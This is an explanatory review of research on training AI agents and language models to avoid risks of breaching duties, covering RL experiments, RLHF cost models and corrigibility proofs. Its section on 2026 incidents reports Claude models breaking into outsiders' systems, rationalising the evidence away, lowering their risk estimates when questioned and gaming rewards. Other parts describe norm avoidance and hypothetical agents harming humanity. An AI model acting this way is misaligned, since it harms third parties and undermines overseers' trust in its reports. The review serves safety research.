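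The first test used a tiny version of Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man eats pellets while a ghost moves at random. After he eats a special pellet, the ghost turns blue and he can eat it for 200 extra points. Under the rules, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. An ordinary agent ate 0.85 ghosts per game, while the agent that gave duties strict priority ate 0.14. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the second agent also ate 0.85 per game.

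In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, the same permission at first had no effect. The agent's description of its surroundings gave the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour, so the agent couldn't tell which ghost the permission covered. Once the description included colour, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

The judge in Alcaraz's system uses arguments to decide whether an exception to a rule applies. For example, taxis may not stop in the road, but the taxi company's side argues that a taxi picking up a passenger is an exception. The police side replies that the exception doesn't apply if there is a parking space nearby. The judge works out which arguments survive and reports a violation if the rule still applies.

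In a simulated town, the trained taxi committed no violations and earned 77 out of a possible 79. In a second version, where time without a passenger was not penalised, it earned the maximum of 140.5 by waiting until evening to collect its passenger, because the rules allowed a taxi to speed if it was running late with a passenger in the evening. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A risk penalty wouldn't have discouraged it, because the taxi ran no risk of a violation under the rules as written.

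### Restraining bolts

A trainer can also write duties in logic and attach a separate reward or penalty to each. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and called it a restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their version rewards the agent for satisfying each rule. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that these rewards can teach an agent to waste time.

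Conditional rules cause a problem. An agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't cut it down" whenever it isn't at a tree, so it earns the reward for obeying the rule without doing anything in particular. In one example, a merchant earns 50 for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it sells at the market. Bandits attack it on the way, and it can either fight and move on or keep making hopeless attempts to escape.

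Let $r$ be the reward for each step in which the merchant satisfies the rule against cutting wood, and let the discount factor be 0.9. To make the merchant leave the tree alone, $r$ has to exceed the discounted value of the wood:

$$r > 50 + 100 \times 0.9^6 \approx 103.1$$

If $r$ is above about 60.0, the merchant does better by staying with the bandits and collecting $r$ for as long as it can. No value of $r$ makes it both obey the rule and go to market.

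Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations but do not reward compliance. For each rule, a program called an automaton tracks whether the agent's history amounts to a violation, and the agent's state includes the automaton's state. This lets the trainer penalise violations that cannot be identified from a single action, such as failing to reach the market before sunset. The automaton resets after a violation, so the agent still has a reason to avoid further violations.

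An agent can also learn from separate penalties what to do after it has breached a duty. In one test, the merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and another of 120 if it was attacked there and didn't hand over its goods. Its only route led through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though it could have collected more by going through. Neufeld and colleagues chose the sizes of these penalties by trial and error.

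Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) describes the ordered version, in which the designer ranks the duties and an algorithm replaces trial and error by computing penalties large enough to make the best policy respect the ranking. The researchers prove that if the duties don't conflict, an agent that learns the best policy will violate them as little as possible. In their example, reaching the market by a deadline ranks above avoiding danger. The merchant enters a dangerous area once, because it would otherwise be stuck, and gives up some resources to avoid the next one.

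Both kinds of bolt penalise only violations. A merchant that maximises its average return will still avoid risks in proportion to their probability, as it would under any outcome penalty, but nobody has set a threshold above which a risk is unacceptable. The calculation also needs a lot of memory, up to 256 GB in a small grid world with two duties.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Strict priority fails when the agent can't do its task without some risk of violating its highest duty. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car whose highest duty is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries a small risk of collision, so the car stays in the garage, where there is no risk, and ignores its passenger and every lower duty.

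This had already happened in 2022, when Neufeld applied strict priority in the larger Pac-Man maze. Much like Kagan's absolutist huddled in the corner, Pac-Man never left his starting position, because he was in no danger of eating a ghost if he stayed still.

The 2026 paper responds by giving up strict priority. Neufeld and colleagues train many agents with different penalties for each duty and choose among them with a score:

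$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average game score}}{\text{highest possible score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w_i} f_i$$

Here $f_i$ measures compliance with duty $i$, from 0 (the most violations possible) to 1 (no violations), and $w_i$ is the duty's rank, where 1 is the lowest. The number $b$ sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. As $b$ grows, the score approaches a strict ordering by rank.

Suppose the driverless car's only duty is to avoid collisions, and that duty has rank 1. Staying in the garage complies perfectly but earns nothing, while driving earns the highest possible score with a compliance of 0.99.

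| $b$ | Score for staying in the garage | Score for driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 991 |

The car drives if $b$ is below 100. Since the task can add at most 1 to the score, no benefit can make up for losing more than $1/b$ of the compliance, or 10% when $b$ is 10. This is another form of the philosophers' ceiling on benefits. With several duties, however, better compliance with a lower-ranked duty can also make up for more violations of a higher-ranked one.

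Neufeld and colleagues set $b$ to 10 and tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of duties, training five agents for each combination. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a search with runs of that length would take about 2,500 core-hours. They tested the result in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, using a ban on eating ghosts and a conflicting duty to eat one before reaching 100 points. The figures are for agents trained with PPO:

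| Duties | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which Pac-Man ate no ghost in time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 1,498 |
| Don't eat ghosts | 0.005 | – | 839 |
| Eat one by 100 points | – | 6% | 1,441 |
| Both, with the duty to eat one ranked higher | 1.03 | 4% | 909 |

With both duties, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost, and the agent came close. With the same penalties, however, DQN, another standard learning algorithm, broke the higher duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. Agents that learned from images of the game never mastered the conflicting duties, because the penalty for not eating a ghost came too long after the mistake.

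Raising $b$ for another pair of duties only slightly improved compliance with the higher duty, while violations of the lower one rose sharply. In Pac-Man, strict priority therefore seems not to justify the extra violations. The result is weaker evidence about a duty not to kill, where a designer might accept many broken promises to prevent one death. The agents are still trained with fixed penalties for violations, so neither the training nor the score penalises a risk that happened to do no harm.

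### What a strict duty costs

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured how much agents lose by obeying a strict rule. They compared five simulated rescue vehicles on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims and several hazard zones. A user assigns the vehicle one victim, it may meet others on the way, and each victim has a deadline. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm. In one version of the test, it costs no extra time:

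| Agent | How it decides | Saved the assigned victim | Entered hazard zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | goes straight to the assigned victim | 100% | yes |
| Utilitarian | turns aside to help others when that increases total benefit | 63.3% | yes |
| Deontic | goes to the assigned victim but avoids hazards | 81.1% | no |
| Utilitarian-deontic | turns aside to help others but avoids hazards | 50.7% | no |
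| Dutiful | as above, but only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81.1% | no |

Comparing the first and third rows shows that the rule against entering hazard zones led to the assigned victim's death in about 19% of cases. This effect depends on the environment. When each step into a hazard zone took five extra units of time, the amoral agent saved only 72.6% of assigned victims and the deontic agent saved 81.3%, because the safe route was often quicker.

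The dutiful agent in effect ranks avoiding hazards first, keeping its commitment to the assigned victim second, and helping others third. In the version without the time penalty, it rescued 1.54 victims per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so keeping the commitment didn't reduce the total number of rescues.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote these agents' decision rules by hand for a planning program, so none of the agents learned its behaviour. The rules use no probabilities, because the vehicle knows exactly where the hazard zones are and entering one is itself the violation. They don't cover uncertain hazards, such as a street that has a 10% chance of being on fire.

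### Changing the policy directly

Some researchers leave the reward unchanged and change the policy until it satisfies a duty written in logic. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The drone moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and in another direction otherwise. The reward favours the shortest route, but the drone should also keep away from a children's playground.

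A designer can write this duty as a formula requiring the drone to avoid the playground in, say, at least 75% of runs. The formula includes a probability because the wind may make complete avoidance impossible. One algorithm checks whether the drone's best policy satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, a second algorithm calculates how small changes to the policy would affect the probability of compliance, then adjusts the policy until that probability is high enough. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that this makes the trade-off easier to inspect than a penalty hidden in the reward.

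The method responds to risk because the formula limits the probability of a violation, but that limit applies to the run as a whole. If the wind pushes the drone next to the playground, the drone may deliberately cross it, as long as this happens in no more than a quarter of runs.

Makarova and Abbas reassess the risk in every state. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it calculates the probability of compliance after each possible act, removes the acts whose probability is too low, and chooses the remaining act with the highest expected return. It repeats this until no single change improves the policy. Of the trained systems, this one is closest to Filtered Maximization, because it filters acts by risk before maximising reward.

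The algorithm requires the probability of every result of every act, which is realistic only in small or well-understood environments. Even in a grid with six states, it often stopped at a policy that no single change could improve, although a better one existed. With some random choices added, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

A more serious problem is that the algorithm allows every act in states where compliance has become impossible. A drone that had already entered the playground could stay there if that increased its reward. A lexicographic agent would still try to minimise further violations, and the separate penalties gave the merchant a reason to limit the damage.

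### Blocking forbidden acts

The idea of a vetoer that blocks a learner's acts, as in Barrington's second design, predates his paper. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues cite the Ethical Governor that Arkin and colleagues described in 2009, a filter that vetoes an autonomous weapon's actions if they violate its rules. Neufeld describes work from 2018 on "shields", which use a simplified model of the environment to stop a learning agent from entering unsafe states.

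Neufeld's theorem prover can serve as a vetoer too. Before each move, it removes the acts that the rules forbid and lets Pac-Man choose from the rest. If the rules forbid every act, it offers those that violate the fewest of them. In the tiny maze, Neufeld tested the filter on an ordinary agent and on one that had learned to avoid violations:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
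|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary, with filter | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained to avoid violations | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained to avoid violations, with filter | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped the ordinary agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse. Neufeld compares this to a car that drives up to a private road, learns only there that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A car that had already learned the rule would have chosen another route from the start. The ordinary agent could not adapt to the filter because it was active only in the test games. Barrington's maximizer would be able to adapt to the vetoer because it trains with the vetoer in place.

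A filter can also act too late. In the larger maze, Pac-Man could get trapped between two edible ghosts, with no permitted way out. The ordinary agent with the filter ate 0.043 ghosts per game in this maze, while the agent trained to avoid violations ate 0.034 without the filter and 0.021 with it.

This happens because the filter checks only whether the rules forbid an act in the present state, so it will allow a legal act that is likely to lead to a violation ten steps later. Alcaraz adds that if no legal act remains, an agent that has learned only about reward can't tell which of the illegal acts will lead to the fewest violations later. Barrington's vetoer is supposed to block unacceptable *risks*, so it would need an estimate like $N$ as well as a list of rules. Recovery RL comes closer to this because it learns to predict future violations.

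## Can language models be trained this way?

Developers already train language models with something close to a risk penalty. A second model reads each answer and estimates how likely people are to judge it harmful, and the trainer deducts reward when the estimate is high, whether or not the answer hurts anybody. The usual version limits only the average estimate over all answers, which allows some very harmful ones. There is much less published evidence about models that act through software tools, although a series of intrusions in 2026 gives a good idea of what a risk penalty for them would have to measure.

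### A reward model and a cost model

Developers usually start by fine-tuning a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. If two answers score $R_1$ and $R_2$, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to increase its answers' scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer usually counts as one act.

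A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. A detailed reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, but more dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank answers on each quality separately and label every answer safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The labels give the cost $C$ a fixed zero point, because the cost model treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that an answer is harmful. A cost of 0 means an even chance that the answer is harmful, a cost of 5 means a 99.3% chance, and a cost of −10 means a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

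The cost is therefore an estimate of risk, but it concerns how an annotator would label the text, not whether anyone will come to harm. It is also on a logarithmic scale, so several answers can have a low average cost even if their average risk is high.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, using a multiplier that adjusts during training. They trained Alpaca-7B this way for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the final model more helpful. When Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalty weights instead, the lowest and highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness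 at the expense of the other, and the middle ones did worse than the multiplier.

### Safe answers that make up for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues against limiting average cost, because very safe answers can then compensate for unsafe ones. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, yet the second answer is almost certainly harmful. A model that received equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would give a harmful answer about half the time.

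Their method, RePO, penalises only the part of each answer's cost that is above zero. Leaving out the deduction for drift, the trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda \max(0,\, C)\right]$$

Suppose the trainer could improve either of the two answers:

| Change | Costs | Average cost | Average excess over zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 and 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Make the first answer even safer | −16 and 5 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
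| Make the second answer safer | −10 and −1 | −5.5 | 0 |

A penalty on average cost rewards both changes equally, although the first achieves almost nothing. RePO rewards only the second. Its penalty weight $\lambda$ never falls during training, so a run of safe answers doesn't reduce the penalty for the next unsafe one. This suits a duty better than a multiplier does, though Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$, and a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty.

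They trained two models with each method. A cost model judged the answers to one set of prompts, and GPT-4 judged the answers to a largely different set.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
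| Llama 3.2-3B | fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, far below the limit, but 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9%, although GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of the answers from both RePO models to be unsafe.

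Both methods also set a very lenient risk threshold. An answer with a cost of −1 counts as safe, although the cost model's formula gives it a 27% chance of being harmful. To allow a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the trainer would have to lower the limit from zero to about −9.2. The cost model would also have to estimate very small risks accurately, but the one Dai and colleagues used for evaluation put only 86% of answers on the correct side of zero.

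### Worst cases and guarantees

Another way to stop good answers from compensating for bad ones is to train only on the bad ones. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate a batch of answers and update the model using only the lowest-scoring fraction, which approximates a limit on conditional value at risk. They start by using the whole batch and gradually reduce the share they use, because a model trained only on failures early on doesn't learn what a good answer looks like.

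In one test, GPT-2 had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. A larger model, GPT-J, scored −1.51 after ordinary training and −1.11 after risk-averse training, in a single training run. The risk-averse models also wrote less toxic text in two other tests, and their text was only slightly less fluent. However, the training could make an answer contradict its prompt. One review that began by calling a film awful and its plot stupid went on to call the acting fantastic.

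Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to the worst answers for each prompt, and train one model that takes the level of caution as an input. An operator could choose a strict setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction. An adjustable setting is convenient for matters of taste, but a duty would give little protection if the user could weaken it.

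*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test. The algorithm trains the model to stay below the cost limit by a safety margin, then measures its costs on prompts not used in training. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost is over the limit, the algorithm returns no model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 9%. In single trials at five different limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

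The guarantee still covers only the average cost. Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts, and half the answers have a cost of −10 and half a cost of 5. The upper bound on the average cost is about −2.2, so the model passes a limit of zero even though half its answers are harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, which determine only the differences between costs, so a cost of zero no longer necessarily means an even chance of harm. They add that the guarantee may fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

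Some later methods depart further from Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method that leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates an answer. It also describes RAD, which replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

### Agents that use tools

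A model that can run programs or send messages may do harm before anyone reads its output. A risk penalty would apply to a reckless action even when the task succeeded, unlike the method of Dong and colleagues, which learns only from actual harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and the company's later assessment of the intrusions describe how it trains its Claude models, but neither describes a reward that shrinks as an action's estimated risk rises, even if the action turns out well. The nearest equivalent is a set of training tasks that developers have made impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle, so an attempt earns nothing even if it does no damage. As in Barrington's proposal, the reward depends on what the agent ought to do, but the developers don't need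 to estimate the probability of a violation because they know that any attempt breaks the rule.

Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The first version's training included early forms of these tasks. The second version's training left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. The copy's average score for rationalising forbidden actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is most severe, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released model averaged about 4.1.

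Rewarding an agent for succeeding by any means can have the opposite effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which an agent could earn a high score by cheating. The model would then take harmful actions to complete a task. In a simulated version of an attack on another company, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did.

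Anthropic trained an earlier model with a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to collect it by adding more and more disclaimers. A model penalised for risk might likewise learn to avoid the penalty by writing reassuring explanations. Anthropic also built a classifier to stop models from probing the limits of their training environments, and modified the version used in training to avoid teaching models to evade it.

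### The intrusions of 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models entered outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

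Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said after only 1% of its actions that it was dealing with real systems.

During a replay, investigators asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Barrington's example numbers allow up to a 10% risk of breaking a promise, so a 5% risk of intrusion would be forbidden if an intrusion were more than twice as serious as a broken promise. At 1%, an intrusion would have to be more than ten times as serious for the risk to be forbidden. If a trainer used the model's own estimates, the model could therefore get under the threshold by lowering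 them.

A separate copy of the model that saw only the evidence might give a better estimate. Anthropic's tests of its monitoring software support this to some extent. One monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning had led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In another incident, though, the monitor would probably have missed the intrusion if the model hadn't described the harm in its reasoning, so removing the reasoning can also hide evidence.

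The probability that a target is real is only part of the risk. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the test. The risk of breaching a duty not to enter other people's systems without permission is

$$\rho = P(\text{real}) \times P(\text{no permission} \mid \text{real})$$

Mythos 5 underestimated the first factor, and Opus 4.7 underestimated the second. In one replay, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it had permission at 95%, then conceded that it had none when investigators asked who had granted it. It acted against the target in just under 70% of replays, and further evidence that the company was real hardly changed that rate. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 rarely raised the question of permission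 on its own, so a trainer would also have to penalise it for failing to check.

The risks in these incidents are correlated. If an agent makes 20 intrusions and each has an independent 5% chance of affecting a real system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. But if all 20 outcomes depend only on whether the internet connection is real, the chance is 5%. The expected number of violations is one in both cases, so a limit on expected violations would treat them alike. A limit on the chance of any violation would be much more lenient when the risks depend on the same fact.

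Better estimates alone would not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. At one decision point, investigators gave it stronger evidence that its target was real. The share of replays in which it said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was real. A risk penalty is meant to teach an agent to respond to probabilities short of certainty, which Mythos 5 did not do here.

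An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. In a third incident, the model had lost access to its assigned target. When investigators replayed that moment and offered a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an impossible task, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried seven more times during the session.

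### Learning about real risks in a simulation

Developers train many agents in simulated environments, where attacking an imaginary company doesn't violate a duty not to break into real systems. An outcome penalty would never apply there, but a risk penalty could, because the agent may not be able to tell the simulation from a real system. If one in every 100 situations that look the same to the agent is real, attacking carries a 1% risk of violating the duty in each of them, including the 99 simulations.

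Because that proportion is zero in training, the trainer would have to estimate it from the situations the agent will meet in use. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations may make models too ready to assume that they are in one. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds, correctly, that it was in a simulation. In later simulated tests, it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, again correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found no single cause for this kind of reasoning, and milder forms of it didn't become more common during training, so these results don't justify blaming the reward alone.

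A trainer can avoid part of the problem by choosing a duty that an agent can breach even in a simulation. After the incidents, Anthropic advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that goes online then breaks an instruction whether or not the internet is real, and the trainer can detect and penalise it. The instruction also has to keep influencing the agent's actions throughout a long task. When investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

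## Would agents trained this way be safer?

Agents trained to avoid the risk of breaching duties would probably be safer against dangers that the duties cover and the risk estimates detect, but they could still be dangerous in other ways. Barrington claims that absolute constraints would guard against mistaken goals, prevent catastrophes that an agent correctly judges to be valuable, make exploration safer, and make agents accept correction. Barrington doesn't claim that constraints would completely solve any of these problems, and expects designers to use other safeguards too.

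### A guard against mistaken goals

Barrington imagines an AI agent called Aidan who wants to kill millions of innocent people. The argument for forbidding this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is extremely unlikely that Aidan's designers want him to do this.
2. It is much more likely that Aidan's goals are wrong.
3. If Aidan wants to kill millions of people, one or the other must be true.
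4. So Aidan's goals are almost certainly wrong, and forbidding the killing should improve his behaviour.

Suppose there is a 1 in a billion chance that the designers would want the killing, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that training has given Aidan goals that wrongly favour it. If Aidan wants to kill, the odds that his goals are wrong are 100,000 to 1. We can conclude this without knowing what his goals are. The argument is weaker for milder acts. Designers might often want an agent to break a promise, so an agent that wants to break one may well be right.

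One problem is that training has to instil the duty as well as the goals. If training gives an agent the wrong goals in 1% of cases and fails to instil the duty in 1%, and these failures are independent, both occur in only 1 case in 10,000. If they have the same cause, such as a mistake in both the trainer's risk estimates and its reward, both could occur in 1% of cases. Training a vetoer separately, on different data, would make a shared failure less likely.

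*AI Safety* (2024) raises a more general objection to safeguards, using the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls and is hurt more badly. Similarly, a safeguard could do harm if it only delayed an AI system's first failure until the system was more powerful. This objection assumes that the failure will happen anyway and that nobody uses the extra time to prevent it. It does apply to a duty that an agent follows only until it is clever enough to get around it.

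### Refusing valuable catastrophes

An agent could also cause a catastrophe even if it made no mistake about what is valuable. Barrington supposes that the resources that make 100 humans happy could make a million artificial beings ten times as happy. If happiness adds up, replacing the humans would produce 100,000 times as much of it. An agent that maximised wellbeing would replace them, even though a few engineers plainly have no right to build something that replaces humanity.

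The designers could try to make the agent believe that humans are worth more than any number of these beings. Barrington argues that a false belief is a poor safeguard, because a capable agent may find evidence against it. If the designers make the belief too strong for evidence to change, it may distort the agent's other beliefs. For example, the agent might conclude that humans are valuable because of their DNA, then replace them with creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing. An agent with a duty not to replace humanity doesn't need a false belief, because it can refuse even if it accepts that the replacement would be better.

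This argument depends on the duty covering every way of causing the catastrophe. A duty not to kill would not stop an agent from persuading people to have no more children. An agent that is never allowed to kill for the sake of a better outcome would also be forbidden to kill one person to prevent human extinction. A designer has to judge whether agents will more often be wrong than right about such emergencies.

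### Exploring without disasters

A reinforcement learner has to try acts that don't look best, and some of those acts would be disastrous even if tried only once. Training in a simulator postpones the problem, but no simulator matches the world exactly, and designers want agents to keep learning afterwards. Barrington argues that an agent that already has a duty against extremely harmful acts can explore everything else. It loses little by avoiding those acts, because they are hardly ever the best ones. The duty should also protect the agent from bad data, such as the conversations from which Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to make racist remarks.

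However, the agent can avoid a dangerous act only if it recognises the danger. If a driving simulator contains no children on scooters, neither the car's driving policy nor its risk function learns about them. The duty helps most with dangers that designers can name in advance, such as leaving the road. Barrington's claim that the agent loses little also holds only if the prohibition is narrow. A strict threshold on milder risks would stop the agent from learning that it overestimates some of them.

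### Accepting correction

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets its makers change its goals or switch it off. Researchers have tried to achieve this by making an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. But if the agent expects even slightly more value when nobody presses the button, it has a reason to disable the button, and if it expects slightly less, it has a reason to press the button itself. Barrington's agent may want to keep running, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and another to shut down when someone presses it, so it doesn't need to be indifferent.

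An agent might also accept shutdown because it is unsure of its own goals, though a duty to accept shutdown doesn't depend on that uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an uncertain agent keeps its off-switch because a human's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad. The result weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human is irrational. It may also fail if the agent can disable the switch, get the same information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

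Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives this idea a mathematical form. In the simplest version, an AI assistant can wait for a human's approval, act without it, or switch itself off. The assistant maximises

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

where $U_1$ rewards waiting, $U_2$ keeping the off-switch working, $U_3$ telling the truth, $U_4$ avoiding irreversible effects, and $U_5$ doing the task. The task can contribute at most $B$ in either direction. The weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, with gaps large enough to protect the higher goals. One of the conditions is

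$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

Nayebi proves that, with sufficient weights, the best policy always waits, protects the switch and tells the truth. If $B$ is 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can be enough.

The second term works like a risk penalty. If an act leaves the assistant 95% sure that the switch works, down from 100%, the assistant loses 0.05 times $\alpha_2$, even if the switch turns out to work.

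The proof also covers an assistant that has learned these terms imperfectly. Suppose that, with the weights above, the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the assistant's policy is within 0.01 of the best. In the most favourable case, the chance that it fails to wait, lies or does something irreversible is then at most about 12%. The limit on errors in the learned total is hard to meet, because an agent that maximises a learned score tends to find the situations where the score is wrong.

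Corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi shows that a corrigible assistant can do more harm than good unless the human reliably switches it off when it should stop. The wrong people might also give the orders. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned to be virtuous with models fine-tuned to be subordinate to human authorities. The subordinate models were less inclined towards behaviour that would threaten humanity if the system were very powerful, but users could more easily get them to do other unsafe things.

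### Moral agents that are not safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that an agent can follow respectable moral duties and still endanger everyone. D'Alessandro examines several versions of deontology (the family of moral theories based on duties) that a designer might choose.

One popular version of deontology holds that reasons not to harm are much stronger than reasons to benefit. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains five times as much pleasure as pain. Creating such a life would then be a serious wrong, because each unit of pain outweighs the five units of pleasure that accompany it. On this view, nobody should have children. Mogensen and MacAskill extend the argument to almost every act. Driving to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so changes which people will exist.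 The driver then partly causes the harms those people suffer or inflict. They present this as a problem for deontologists.

An agent that accepted such reasoning might stop acting, but it might also stop everyone else from acting. Deontologists usually say that a duty doesn't require you to minimise violations by other people. As *Duty and Doubt* puts it, "you must attend to your own wrongdoing first and foremost". But D’Alessandro points out that an agent may worry about its own future wrongdoing. Suppose it expects people to use it to create $10^{23}$ new minds, and considers each creation a violation. If it wants to commit as few violations as possible, it would kill the $10^{10}$ people alive now, because that would involve far fewer violations. An agent that also refused to commit violations to prevent later ones might still sterilise people painlessly or persuade them to die out.

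Contractualist theories, which base morality on principles that people could reasonably accept, can lead to the same conclusion. Nobody can consent to being born, so an agent might treat having children as imposing harm without consent. Other theories deny that harms to different people add up, and some propose tossing a weighted coin when an agent can save only one of two groups. An agent following this rule would choose human extinction over the death of half of humanity one time in three.

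Much of this depends on duties that a designer could leave out. A robot with duties not to kill or deceive people has no reason to object to parenthood. Barrington recommends constraints for safety, and D'Alessandro also thinks safety should come before morality when the two conflict and the danger is great enough. D'Alessandro criticises adding safety rules to a full moral theory, because the theory might require something that the rules forbid.

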